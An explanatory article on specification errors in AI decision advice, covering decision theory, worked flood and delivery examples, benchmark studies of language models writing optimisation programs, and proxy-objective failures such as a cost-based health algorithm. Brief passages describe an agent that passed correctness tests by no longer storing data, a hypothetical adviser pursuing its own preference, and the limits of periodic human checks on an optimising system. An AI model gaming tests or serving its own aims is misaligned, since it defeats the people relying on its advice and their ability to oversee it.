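# Specification errors and flawed assumptions in AI-based decision advice

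## What is a specification error in decision advice?

An AI adviser is a system that recommends an action. It may be a language model answering a question about a job offer, a score that ranks patients by risk, or an optimisation program that plans delivery routes. Every adviser works from a specification, which consists of the options, the objective, the data and the assumptions about the world. A specification error is a difference between that specification and the decision the person actually faces, including what that person cares about. It is often caused by a flawed assumption, which is a false or unsupported belief about the world that may never have been stated. An adviser can reason correctly from a faulty specification and still recommend the wrong action.

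### The error of the third kind

The distinction between a wrong question and a wrong calculation is older than the computer. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical calculating engines in the nineteenth century, recalled that two members of Parliament had asked him whether the right answers would come out if someone entered the wrong figures. He could not understand the confusion behind their question. He did say he could build his Analytical Engine so that an operator could stop it after it had received a question, turn every movable wheel to some other digit and restart it, and the next calculation would still be correct. This would protect the calculation from damage, but it would not correct a wrong question, because the protection starts only after the question has been entered.

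In hypothesis testing, statisticians recognise two errors, rejecting a true hypothesis and failing to reject a false one. Kimball (1957), in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, named a third, "giving the right answer to the wrong problem", and illustrated it mostly from his own experience as a consultant. In one case, an engineer brought a statistician nineteen particle sizes, explained that his method missed anything smaller than 0.7, and asked how to estimate the mean and variance of a normal distribution from such a cut-off sample. The statistician gave him a reprint on that subject. But the engineer had chosen the nineteen diameters himself and measured what percentage of the particles exceeded each one, so the percentages were the real data and the problem required a different method. The mistake was discovered only because one of the engineer's computed values fell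 far outside a table in the reprint.

Kimball blamed poor communication between clients who think a full explanation would waste time and consultants who do not ask for one. He put more of the responsibility on the consultant, and compared a statistician who makes this error to a physician who gives arsenic instead of aspirin.

Management theorists then extended the idea from statistics to decisions in general. *Dialectical Decision Theory*, a paper in the journal Management Science, treated the error of the third kind as solving the wrong decision problem and offered a method of structured opposition to reduce it. Mitroff and Featheringham (1974), in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, defined it as a probability: how likely it is that someone has solved a different problem from the one that needed solving. Nobody can calculate that probability without an independent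 way to recognise the right problem, so the definition has been more useful as a concept than as a measure. An article in the magazine Significance credits the statistician George Box with a more practical version, in which the big approximation is between the problem one wants to solve and the formal problem one writes down, and the small approximation is in solving the formal problem.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that machines that make choices may pursue a goal other than the one people intended. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learns military strategy from war games may choose a strategy that wins on points but loses the country, if the game's rules for victory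 differ from what the country wants. Since such machines act too fast for anyone to step in, he wrote, people had better be sure that the purpose they put in is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

### The parts of a decision problem

To say where a specification has gone wrong, one needs a list of what belongs in it. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, assemble one from statistical decision theory and the economics of information. A decision problem has a set of actions *A* and an uncertain state of the world *θ*, such as whether a flight will be late. It has probabilities for the possible states, and information (a forecast, say) that shifts those probabilities to an updated set of beliefs *q*. Last comes a scoring rule *S*(*a*, *θ*), which gives the value of taking action *a* when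 the state turns out to be *θ*. The best action is the one with the highest expected score:

*a*\* = the action *a* in *A* that maximises E[*S*(*a*, *θ*)], with *θ* distributed according to *q*.

A recommendation is the result of applying this calculation to the specification. Few advisers do the calculation explicitly, and a language model may only approximate it in prose, but the formula is a standard for judging any of them.

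In *Decision Theory*, their entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steele and Stefánsson describe the orthodox theory as a minimal account of rationality. Under this theory, people should prefer the option with the greatest expected desirability, but the theory does not assess whether their desires are appropriate and their beliefs reasonable. Specification errors occur in these inputs to the formula. They are also easy to make. Hullman and her co-authors examined 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in how people decide with AI predictions, and only 10 had, in at least one condition, given participants enough information to work out the best decision.

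For example, a town faces a 0.2 probability of a flood that would do 20 million in damage. It can do nothing, halve the damage by buying sandbags for 1 million, or prevent it entirely by building a wall for 4 million. It wants the lowest expected total cost.

| Option | Price | Expected damage | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.2 × 20 = 4 | 4 |
| Sandbags | 1 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 3 |
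| Wall | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Sandbags are the best choice, but an adviser working from a faulty specification might recommend something else. Regret is the value lost by following that recommendation instead of taking the best available action. It is judged by the true objective, which is what the town wants from the decision, whether or not anyone has written it down. If the adviser recommends doing nothing and the town follows that advice, its true expected cost is 4 million instead of 3 million, so the regret is 1 million.

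Regret in this sense does not depend on luck. If the town buys sandbags and the river doesn't flood, buying them was still the right decision. Hullman and colleagues similarly point out that someone who carries an umbrella because of a forecast has not made a mistake if the day stays dry.

### Where an error can enter

The next table lists six specifications for the flood adviser, one correct and five faulty. The adviser calculates the costs, which are in millions. The regret is the town's true loss.

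| Specification | Do nothing | Sandbags | Wall | Recommendation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 | 3 | 4 | Sandbags | 0 |
| Probability given as 0.25 | 5 | 3.5 | 4 | Sandbags | 0 |
| Probability given as 0.05 | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | Do nothing | 1 |
| Only 40% of the damage counted | 1.6 | 1.8 | 4 | Do nothing | 1 |
| Benefit of sandbags lost in translation | 4 | 5 | 4 | Do nothing or wall | 1 |
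| A warning system left off the list | 4 | 3 | 4 | Sandbags | 0.9 |

**Options.** In the last row, all the adviser's figures are correct, but its list of options omits a warning system that the town could have installed for 0.5 million. The system would have cut the damage by 60%, for an expected cost of 0.5 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.1 million. Sandbags therefore carry a regret of 0.9 million, however well the adviser chooses among the three options it has.

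An adviser that counts only 40% of the damage may be counting insured buildings and leaving out lost wages and ruined belongings. It is then using insured loss as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the true objective. Here the proxy is so poor that doing nothing looks cheapest.

The adviser could be given a mistaken flood probability of 0.05 because of faulty data or a faulty assumption. In the first case, the town had 20 floods in 100 seasons, but its archive has lost the records of 15. In the second, the archive is complete and shows 5 floods in 100 seasons, but new building upstream has since made the river more dangerous, and someone assumed that the past was still a guide. The probability and the regret are the same in both cases, but better record-keeping would fix only the first.

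Accurate records can also measure the wrong thing. If the town had laid sandbags before every earlier flood, its records would show an average loss of 10 million. An adviser that took this for the damage to an undefended town would rate doing nothing and laying sandbags equally, at 2 million each. Zhang and Coston (2026) study this error, which they call decision dependency, in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*. A child-welfare agency wants to know the risk a child faces without intervention, but its records include children who received help. The agency needs E[*Y*(0) | *X*], the expected outcome without intervention for a child with features *X*. A model trained on all the records instead estimates E[*Y* | *X*], the expected outcome under the agency's past decisions. Such a model can predict the recorded outcomes well and still rate children as low-risk when intervention was what protected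 them.

Zhang and Coston had language models from OpenAI and Anthropic write the prediction code. Without a hint in the prompt, none of the six models in their first round dealt with the problem in child welfare or healthcare; among five newer models, 23% of the child-welfare responses and 2% of the healthcare responses did. Once the prompt named the target, the assumption behind it and the procedure, the rate rose to 99–100%. So the models could write the right code, but without a hint they mostly failed to identify that the problem called for it.

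Specification errors can arise when a description is translated into a formal problem, a step increasingly done by language models. In the flood example, a program might include the price of the sandbags but omit their effect on damage, so sandbags would appear to cost 1 + 4 = 5 million. The program would still run and return an answer. *COOPA* (2026), which presents a system of language-model agents for operations research (the mathematics of planning and scheduling), treats this translation as the main bottleneck. It notes that running a program exposes syntax errors and crashes, but not a formulation that executes and fails to match the description. *OR-License* (2026) tested eleven models on complete projects in the same field. Coding and delivery made up the largest class of errors for only two models; for the other nine, the largest class was in the formulation. For Grok 4.6, mistakes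 about the objective or about what is uncertain and who knows what made up 69% of the recorded errors. These figures are shares of the errors in the runs that the researchers annotated, so they show where each model goes wrong but give little indication of how often.

### Other ways for advice to go wrong

A failure in decision advice is a specification error if giving the adviser a correct specification eliminates the regret.

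A calculation error is separate from a specification error and does not remove it. If an adviser has all the right flood figures but multiplies them incorrectly, anyone who redoes the calculation from the same figures can find the mistake. In a blog post about an earlier version of the decision-experiments paper, Jessica Hullman lists several losses of this type for human decision-makers: misreading the information, failing to update beliefs correctly on it, and failing to choose the best action given those beliefs. She treats misunderstanding the task as a separate complication because it can be mistaken for any of the others.

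The same division applies in software engineering. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a requirement gap, between what people want and what they wrote down, from a model gap, between the real world and the conditions a test assumes. Both lie outside the loop in which an AI agent writes a program and a test accepts or rejects it. A third gap, the evaluation gap, lies inside the loop and occurs when the test passes a program that breaks the written requirements. A formal proof can close the evaluation gap but not the other two, because it starts from the requirements and the assumed conditions and cannot show that either is right.

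The boundary is less clear when the adviser writes part of its own specification. Krentsel and colleagues describe agents that invent a requirement nobody stated, or rely on a software interface that does not exist. For practical purposes, these are best counted as specification errors too, whoever introduced them, because checking the working against the specification does not reveal them either.

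An adviser with its own aims is a separate problem. Suppose training has left the flood adviser with a preference for walls, and it recommends one whatever figures it receives. Correcting the probability does not help, because the adviser is not serving the town's objective. Wiener described this danger in the same article as the bottle factory, using the example of a clever Greek slave who ends up directing his less intelligent Roman master. The bottle factory has no aims of its own and only follows its program, so a better program would fix the problem.

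Bad behaviour alone does not show whether the specification or the agent's goals are at fault. Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to speed up a data store and achieved a sixfold gain while passing every correctness test. Its program had stopped storing the test values, which followed a pattern, and instead recalculated them when a test needed them. Two gaps are enough to explain what looks like cheating, without supposing that the agent had any goal except a higher score. Nobody had written down that the system must keep the values clients give it, and the benchmark used values that a program could predict.

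### When an error changes the choice

A specification error does harm only when it changes the choice or keeps a better option off the list. The town that puts the flood probability at 0.25 is wrong, but it still buys the sandbags it should have bought, because sandbags are the cheapest option for any probability between 0.1 and 0.3.

A larger error therefore doesn't always cost more. An adviser that counts only 60% of the damage still recommends sandbags, because it estimates their expected cost at 2.2 million, against 2.4 million for doing nothing, so the regret is zero. If it counts only 40%, the regret is 1 million. A probability estimate of 0.01 is much further from the truth than 0.05 but costs the town no more. Errors can also cancel out. The same error in every option's cost doesn't change their ranking, and a town that halves the probability and doubles the damage still gets the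 correct expected costs.

In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) planted seven modelling faults, one at a time, in a simulator that predicts how fast different designs for serving a language model will run. For each fault, they looked for pairs of workloads on which the faulty simulator recommended the same design. The fault distorted the predictions on both workloads, but the original simulator recommended that design for only one of them. The researchers then asked thirteen language models to choose a design for each of 58 such problems, giving them the faulty simulator's code and output without telling them what had been changed.

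Always trusting the simulator would score 50%. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were nearly as accurate as they had been with the sound simulator, while the other eleven models scored closer to 50%. Models that spotted the fault did not always choose correctly, and even the strongest sometimes rejected a correct recommendation, which shows that finding an error and judging whether it matters are separate skills. Half the problems had a harmful fault by design, so the experiment does not measure how often modelling faults matter in ordinary work.

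An error that is harmless in one decision may do harm in the next. With the probability at 0.25, the town buys the right defences but expects them to cost 3.5 million in all, when the correct figure is 3 million. If its treasurer uses that forecast to decide how much to hold in reserve, and cuts the road budget to do it, the error may well change that second decision.

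## What happens when the adviser is given the wrong problem?

An adviser can end up solving the wrong problem in three ways. The person may ask about a means they have already chosen, or list too few options. Or the person may describe the problem accurately, but the adviser translates it into the wrong formal problem. Researchers have measured this third kind of error most closely, because experts can count the mistakes in the optimisation programs that language models write.

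### Asking about a means instead of the end

Programmers and help-desk staff use the term "XY problem" for cases where someone wants to achieve Y, believes that X is the way to do it, and asks only about X. The name goes back to Eric S. Raymond's guide to asking technical questions, which warned against asking "How can I use X to do Y?" and advised people to ask how to do Y instead.

Suppose the flood town's council has settled on a wall and asks an adviser which contractor would build it most cheaply. The adviser compares the bids correctly and finds that the lowest is 4 million. Sandbags would have reduced the town's expected cost to 3 million, so the regret is 1 million, and comparing the bids better can't reduce it. Kimball's engineer made the same kind of mistake when he asked about cut-off samples instead of his particle sizes.

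A question that names both X and Y at least gives the adviser enough information to suggest an alternative, but the council's question about contractors doesn't mention flooding. Yet it would be a good question if the council had already compared the alternatives, or if the law required a wall. The wording would be the same either way, so the adviser can't tell from the question alone whether the specification is wrong. A human consultant might ask what the wall is for, but whether AI advisers do so is an empirical question.

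### A list of options that is too short

Someone who asks about the end may still leave out the best way to reach it. Let *A* be everything the person could do, *A*′ the shorter list that the adviser works from, and *V*(*a*) the expected value of action *a* by the true objective. If the adviser picks the best action on its list, then

regret = (highest *V*(*a*) in *A*) − (highest *V*(*a*) in *A*′).

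For the town that forgot to include the warning system among its options, the loss was 0.9 million. The loss is calculated the same way in an XY problem, where someone asks about their chosen solution instead of the underlying problem, because a question about contractors limits the options to walls. The output shows no sign of the loss, because the adviser still ranks the options it has and puts one first.

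In an optimisation program, the list of options is harder to inspect because nobody writes it out. The program has decision variables, which are the quantities it may set, and constraints, which are the rules those quantities must obey. Every combination that obeys the rules is an option, so one missing variable can remove thousands of options. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of the errors language models make when they write such programs, describes a crew-scheduling program with variables for assigning captains but none for first officers. It can return a schedule that looks complete but assigns no first officer to any flight. In another example, a supply-planning program has a single shipment quantity for each route when the problem calls for a separate quantity for each demand scenario, so it cannot send more goods when demand is high.

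Faulty programs often exclude options they should allow. *ORSMT* (2026) uses automated logic to compare the mathematics a language model writes with the code meant to implement it, and analyses 1,905 outputs that failed the comparison. In 1,232 of them, the code excluded decisions that the mathematics allowed. In 1,114, it allowed decisions that the mathematics excluded, so at least 441 programs did both.

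### From a description to a formal problem

To turn a description into an optimisation program, someone first writes a mathematical model with variables, an objective and constraints. They then write code for a solver, a program that searches for the best solution to a formal problem. A rule that requires exactly two depots may become "at most two" in the model, or the code may omit the rule even though the model is correct. If the code still runs and returns an answer, the mistake is a silent formulation error.

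Li and colleagues built a taxonomy of 83 error types with the help of operations-research experts. Of these, 18 concern the objective, 18 the decision variables, 31 the constraints and 16 the code. A small delivery problem shows how several of the main types work. Two vans have to make a day's deliveries, and there are two possible plans.

| Plan | First van | Second van | Longest route | Total |
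|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 10 hours | 2 hours | 10 hours | 12 hours |
| Even | 7 hours | 7 hours | 7 hours | 14 hours |

**Substituted objective.** The company delivers chilled food, which may get warm by the end of a long route, so it asks for the longest route to be as short as possible. If *L*ₖ is the number of hours that van *k* drives, the objective is to minimise the largest *L*ₖ, and the even plan is best. An adviser that minimises the sum of the *L*ₖ picks the uneven plan, because it takes 12 hours in total rather than 14, and reports it as optimal. The uneven plan is optimal for total driving time, but its longest route is 3 hours longer than the even plan's.

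This is easy to overlook because both objectives are about driving time, and total driving time would be the right one for a company trying to save on wages. The substitution also does no harm on some days. If the even plan took 5 hours per van, it would be better on both measures, and a manager who checked the advice that day would find nothing wrong.

A program's objective may include the right quantity but push it in the wrong direction. Reversing the whole objective often produces an obviously bad plan, such as one that runs up every cost the rules allow, but reversing the sign of a single term is harder to spot. In Li and colleagues' example, a warehouse program minimises the cost of shipping, storage and shortages, but the shortage penalty has a minus sign. Each unfilled order lowers the calculated cost, so the program leaves orders unfilled. Checking only that the formula includes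 a shortage penalty would not reveal the error.

**Hard constraint softened.** Suppose the company does want the fewest total hours, but no driver may work more than 8, so only the even plan is allowed. If the program replaces the limit with a penalty of 0.5 for each hour above 8, the uneven plan scores 12 + 2 × 0.5 = 13 and the even plan scores 14, so the program picks the uneven plan. It picks the even plan only if the penalty is more than 1 per hour. The taxonomy's example is a chemical plant whose tank must never fall below a safety level. If the penalty is small enough, the program lets the tank run low whenever that saves money.

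The opposite mistake is to turn a preference into a hard constraint. A company might want the fewest total hours, and prefer balanced routes only when they add no time. A program that requires equal routes must choose the even plan, which takes 2 extra hours. If the even plan's routes actually took 7 and 6.5 hours, the program would reject both plans and report that the problem has no solution.

A program can give bad advice when a coefficient is attached to the wrong item. Suppose a company has two vans, one costing 100 a day to put on the road and the other 60. If both have to go out, the company pays 160 however it divides the stops, so these costs shouldn't affect the division. If the program adds these costs for every leg of a route, each stop moved to the cheaper van appears to save 40, and the program overloads that van.

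### How often the errors occur

To see which errors arise in practice, Li and colleagues had thirteen language models write programs for the same 484 problems, and operations-research experts reviewed all 6,292 outputs. The share with at least one error ranged from 14.9% for Kimi-K2.5 to 86.6% for Qwen3-4b, a very small model that mostly failed at the code. Experts found errors in the decision variables in 1,126 outputs, in the constraints in 571 and in the objective in 92. A variable error may mean treating a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to open a warehouse, as a quantity that can take a value like 0.4.

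Substituted and reversed objectives are the easiest errors to explain and, on these 484 problems, among the rarest. That may be because short benchmark problems usually state their objective explicitly. In the complete projects of *OR-License*, by contrast, most of Grok 4.6's recorded errors were mistakes about the objective or about uncertainty. The 484 problems were also easy for the best models of the time. The researchers left out GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro because they expected these models to make too few errors to study.

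DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote fully correct programs for 81.2% of those problems. It did far worse on RetailOpt-190, a harder benchmark that Lian, Sun and colleagues (2026) built in *ReLoop*. In each of its 190 problems, a retailer decides how much of each product to order and when. A typical problem has three to five products, four to eight periods and 10 to 30 constraints that affect one another. For example, a long delivery time is a reason to order early, while a short shelf life is a reason to order late. The researchers wrote 38 problem designs, each with five numerical versions and a handwritten reference program, and used a solver to find the lowest cost. A model's answer counts as correct if its cost is within 0.01% of the reference, or if both programs find that no solution exists.

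DeepSeek-V3.2's code returned a solution that obeyed all the constraints in the code (a feasible solution) on 91.1% of the 190 problems, but its answer was correct on only one (0.5%). The same study ran the models on MAMO-ComplexLP, which has 203 shorter problems whose constraints are mostly independent of each other.

| Problems | Model | Feasible solution | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetailOpt-190 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 0.5% |
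| RetailOpt-190 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.1% | 22.6% |
| MAMO-ComplexLP | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.6% | 60.1% |
| MAMO-ComplexLP | Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1% | 70.4% |

On the retail problems, DeepSeek's code ran more often than Claude's but was correct far less often, so a retailer who chose between them by how often the code ran would have chosen the worse adviser.

Some of the retail errors are serious. The reference program tracks stock by its remaining shelf life, and Lian and colleagues report that language models often number the ages backwards, so that fresh goods expire immediately. A program that fails to set the opening stock of older goods to zero can meet demand with goods that don't exist, at a total cost near zero. Other errors are small, such as charging a night's storage for goods that have already expired, but they also count as failures at a tolerance of 0.01%, so the 0.5% figure doesn't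 mean that every other plan was useless. Still, loosening the tolerance to 1% raises DeepSeek's score only to 3.7% and Claude's to 26.8%.

Accuracy is much higher on simple problems, even for weak models. In *SemOPT*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, with a plain prompt. It scored 87.2% on EasyLP, a set of standard linear problems, and 41.4% on the harder ComplexLP. A correction method they trained raised these scores to 97.6% and 82.9%. *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, a survey by Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026), reports a best result of 97.3% on NL4Opt, a set of 289 linear problems.

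Such problems usually supply every number in the text, ready to use. *NLData2Opt* (Liu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) took problems from two existing benchmarks and moved the numbers into separate tables. Some versions added irrelevant columns, while others required the model to calculate a figure, such as profit from revenue and expenses, or forecast one from past values. Moving the numbers out of the text was generally enough to lower scores. The best average score among the ten language models tested, which included Claude Opus 4.6, was 0.77 out of 1. The score includes partial credit for a total close to the right one, so 0.77 does not mean that 77% of the programs were correct.

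Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so the exact rates are probably out of date. But the task affects the rates enough to matter for any comparison. The same model's rate fell from 81.2% to 0.5% when the problems changed, although some of the drop occurred because the two studies judged correctness differently.

### Why the solver gives no warning

A solver works only on the program it receives. Suppose the description calls for the lowest value of *f* among a set of permitted plans *F*, but the program contains a different objective *f*′ and a different set *F*′. The solver returns

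*x*′ = the plan in *F*′ with the lowest *f*′(*x*).

"Optimal" means that no other plan in *F*′ has a lower value of *f*′. The calculation uses neither *f* nor *F*, so the solver's output cannot depend on them. In the van example, the solver correctly finds that 12 is less than 14.

Some formulation errors produce a message. The solver reports that no solution exists if the constraints contradict one another, and that the problem is unbounded if a missing limit lets the objective improve forever. An error that leaves the problem solvable triggers neither message. Peran and colleagues attribute 21–31% of failures to pure coding errors, and these are the errors a language model can fix by reading the solver's error messages.

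In experiments by Lian and colleagues, repairing programs that failed to run did little to make the answers correct. When they prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to work through the retail problems in stages, 93.7% of its programs ran and 31.1% gave the correct answer. Sending error messages back for repair raised the share that ran to 99.5%, but the share that was correct did not change. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the same kind of repair raised the share that ran from 53.2% to 97.4% and the share that was correct from 3.7% to 5.8%.

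Asking the language model to review its own work helps somewhat more, but not much. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, three rounds of self-review fixed 66.7% of the errors that had stopped the code or left it without a feasible solution, but 21.4% of those that had produced a wrong answer without warning. A likely reason, given by Lian and colleagues, is that the model has the same gaps in its reasoning when it reviews a program as when it wrote it. Tests that change an input and check whether the answer changes can find some missing constraints, but most of the faulty programs in *ORSMT* passed ReLoop's test of this kind.

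### When the answer key is wrong

Researchers usually judge these programs by comparing the final value with an answer key, so a wrong program can pass. Suppose the chilled-food company's program omits the 8-hour limit on drivers. While the even plan is available, the program still returns the right answer of 7 hours. On a day when the best plan includes an 8.5-hour route, a correct program would report that no permitted plan exists, but this one would assign the route anyway.

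Of the thirteen models that Li and colleagues examined, SIRL-Qwen2.5-7B matched the reference value most often, on 90.3% of the problems. Its developers had trained it with rewards based on solver results. But experts judged only 71.9% of its programs fully correct, and they found errors in 20.4% of those that had matched. Across the models, the share of matching programs with errors ranged from 1.0% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 31.1% for ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B.

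The answer keys contain mistakes. Peran and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 15–54% of benchmark annotations, with the highest rate in IndustryOR, a set of 100 industrial problems. They put the rate for MAMO's complex problems at 20% or more, which makes the scores of 60.1% and 70.4% on that set uncertain. The survey treats published scores as optimistic upper bounds, but a wrong key can also cause a correct program to be marked wrong, so the true accuracy could be higher or lower. RetailOpt-190's answers were verified by hand, so faulty keys probably don't explain DeepSeek's 0.5%.

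*Certified Evaluation for LLMs in Optimization Modeling*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes comparing the formulations by representing each one as a graph and checking whether the graphs match. This avoids accepting an incorrect program that happens to produce the right final value. The method still requires a correct formulation to compare against, which someone asking for advice on a new problem doesn't have.

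## What happens when the stated objective leaves something out?

In the delivery example, the company stated its objective correctly, but the program minimised something else. A stated objective can also be incomplete before any translation begins, because the person asking for advice, or the adviser's designer, specified only part of the true objective.

Some goals are hard to measure, and most people care about more things than they can list. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe a service that recommends content. Its designers can easily measure advertising revenue, but the quality of engagement is costly to measure and the well-being of a community is extremely difficult to measure. They therefore give the system a proxy based on revenue and engagement, much as the flood town's adviser counted only insured losses.

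### How a proxy can predict well and advise badly

Suppose a household with 40,000 in savings asks an adviser to plan the best renovation it can, where more spending always buys a better house. The household also wants money in reserve but doesn't mention it. Let *h* be the amount spent on the house and *s* the savings that remain, both in tens of thousands, so that *h* + *s* = 4. The value of a plan to the household is

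*U* = 10 − 4/2ʰ − 4/2ˢ.

Each extra 10,000 spent on the house halves the first penalty. Each 10,000 taken out of savings doubles the second penalty, and negative savings represent debt.

| Renovation | Savings | Value to the household |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40,000 | 5.75 |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 7.5 |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 8 |
| 30,000 | 10,000 | 7.5 |
| 40,000 | 0 | 5.75 |
| 60,000 | −20,000 | −6.1 |
| 100,000 | −60,000 | −246 |

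Now suppose that no household in the adviser's records spent more than 20,000. In those records, higher spending always goes with a better result, so spending is an excellent predictor of value. The households stopped at 20,000 because they cared about their savings, which kept the proxy in line with the true objective. An adviser that maximises only spending doesn't take savings into account, so it will recommend spending past the best plan and into debt.

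A proxy can also fail on cases within the range of past ones. If two patients are equally ill but one has trouble getting to a clinic, her medical bills will be lower. A ranking by bills will then put her below the other patient, even if bills track illness closely across all patients.

### A health score that predicted costs

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found this error in a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra-care programmes. These programmes provide dedicated nurses and more appointments for people with complex needs. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

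The researchers worked with a large academic hospital that automatically selected patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, and included the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health. The algorithm did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year, and the health system treated that prediction as a measure of need.

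The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of predicted risk, care later cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

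The reason is that the health system spent less on Black patients than on White patients who were just as ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, and to distrust and discrimination in dealings with doctors. An algorithm that predicted costs accurately was therefore bound to underestimate how ill Black patients were, and predicting costs more accurately would not have helped.

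To see how much this changed the selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new predictors on the hospital's data, using the same method but a different target for each. The table describes the 3% of patients that each predictor ranked highest. Avoidable costs are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

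| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three predictors perform reasonably well on every outcome, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would have had little reason to reject total costs as the target. But the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first target to the last.

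The doctors who reviewed the scores corrected only a small part of the error. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced a group that was 18.3% Black, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have produced one that was 29.2% Black.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then changed only the target, to one that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and kept the same patients, inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

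Choosing costs made some sense, since the programme was partly meant to save money. Illness is also a proxy. The true objective is presumably the benefit of extra care, which is the difference between a patient's health with the programme and without it. Health systems assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most, because estimating the benefit for each patient is much harder. If the programme can do little for some very sick patients, ranking by illness will also misdirect some of the help. The figure of 46.5% is therefore the result of selecting patients by chronic illness, which is the best way to select them only if the sickest do benefit most.

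Researchers have since used the case to develop ways of choosing a target. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a method called AEquity on the same three targets. Its developers report that a sample of 1,024 records, 3% of the data, was enough to identify the target with the least bias. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the case to examine the choice of input features as well as the target. In 2020, Congress asked the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality to review health-care algorithms that use race and ethnicity, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*. A review limited to such algorithms could miss errors like that of the cost algorithm, which did not use race.

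### When continued optimisation makes things worse

The hospital used its score to select a fixed share of patients, which limited the harm the proxy could do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study what happens when a system keeps optimising an incomplete proxy. In their model, the world has *L* attributes, and the true objective *U* rises with every one of them. The proxy rises with only *J* < *L* of the attributes and ignores the rest. Resources are limited, so a function *C* that also rises with every attribute must stay at or below zero. In the household example, *C* = *h* + *s* − 4. The system changes the world step by step until the proxy approaches its highest attainable value.

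If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. While an omitted attribute is above that level, the system can reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. The household's adviser would spend all the savings and then borrow as much as the bank allowed.

That need not be a disaster, because the lowest level may be tolerable. The theorem gives the conditions under which the person ends up arbitrarily worse off, meaning the final value can fall below any level *u*.

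- For every *u*, the feasible states worth at least *u* form a compact set, which means a closed and bounded one. Roughly, pushing any attribute far enough in either direction makes the state either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough for the value to drop below *u* before the attribute reaches its floor.

The household example illustrates the proof for *u* = 0. For a plan to be worth at least 0, the savings penalty 4/2ˢ must be less than 10, so *s* must be above about −1.32, which is a debt of 13,200. Since *h* + *s* = 4, the renovation must then cost less than about 53,200. But if the bank will lend more than 13,200, the adviser will choose a larger renovation, because the proxy counts only *h*, and will end with a plan worth less than 0. The same argument works for *u* = −100 or *u* = −1,000,000 if the bank will lend enough, and for any search method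 that keeps improving the proxy.

When the set of good plans is bounded, the reason is usually diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that three conditions are together sufficient for the set to be bounded: *U* and *C* are each a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute; *C* rises at no less than some minimum rate; and the value gained per unit of resources never rises as an attribute grows, and falls towards zero. The household meets all three.

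If the household's value were 2*h* + *s* instead, moving money from savings to the house would always add value, so maximising *h* would keep helping. If the bank refused to lend, the adviser would stop at a renovation of 40,000. That plan is worth 5.75, which would leave the household no worse off than when it started but 2.25 below the best plan.

The loss in the paper's numerical example is more limited than the loss described by the theorem. The recommendation service in the example has four attributes. Their sum is the total value, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Optimising any two attributes eventually takes the total below its starting level, but a system that divided all its resources equally between two would still reach a total of about 14.1, against a maximum of 20.

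### Remedies in the same model

One remedy is to forbid the system from changing any attribute that the proxy leaves out. If the proxy values the named attributes correctly when the others are fixed, every gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in the true objective. But freezing the household's savings at 40,000 would rule out any renovation. The rule is useful only when there are unused resources or the system can trade the named attributes against one another. It also requires the system to hold constant a long list of things that nobody has written down.

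Another remedy is for the person to check the system at regular intervals and change the proxy or stop it. This does not work against every possible system. In the worst case, the system destroys a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once.

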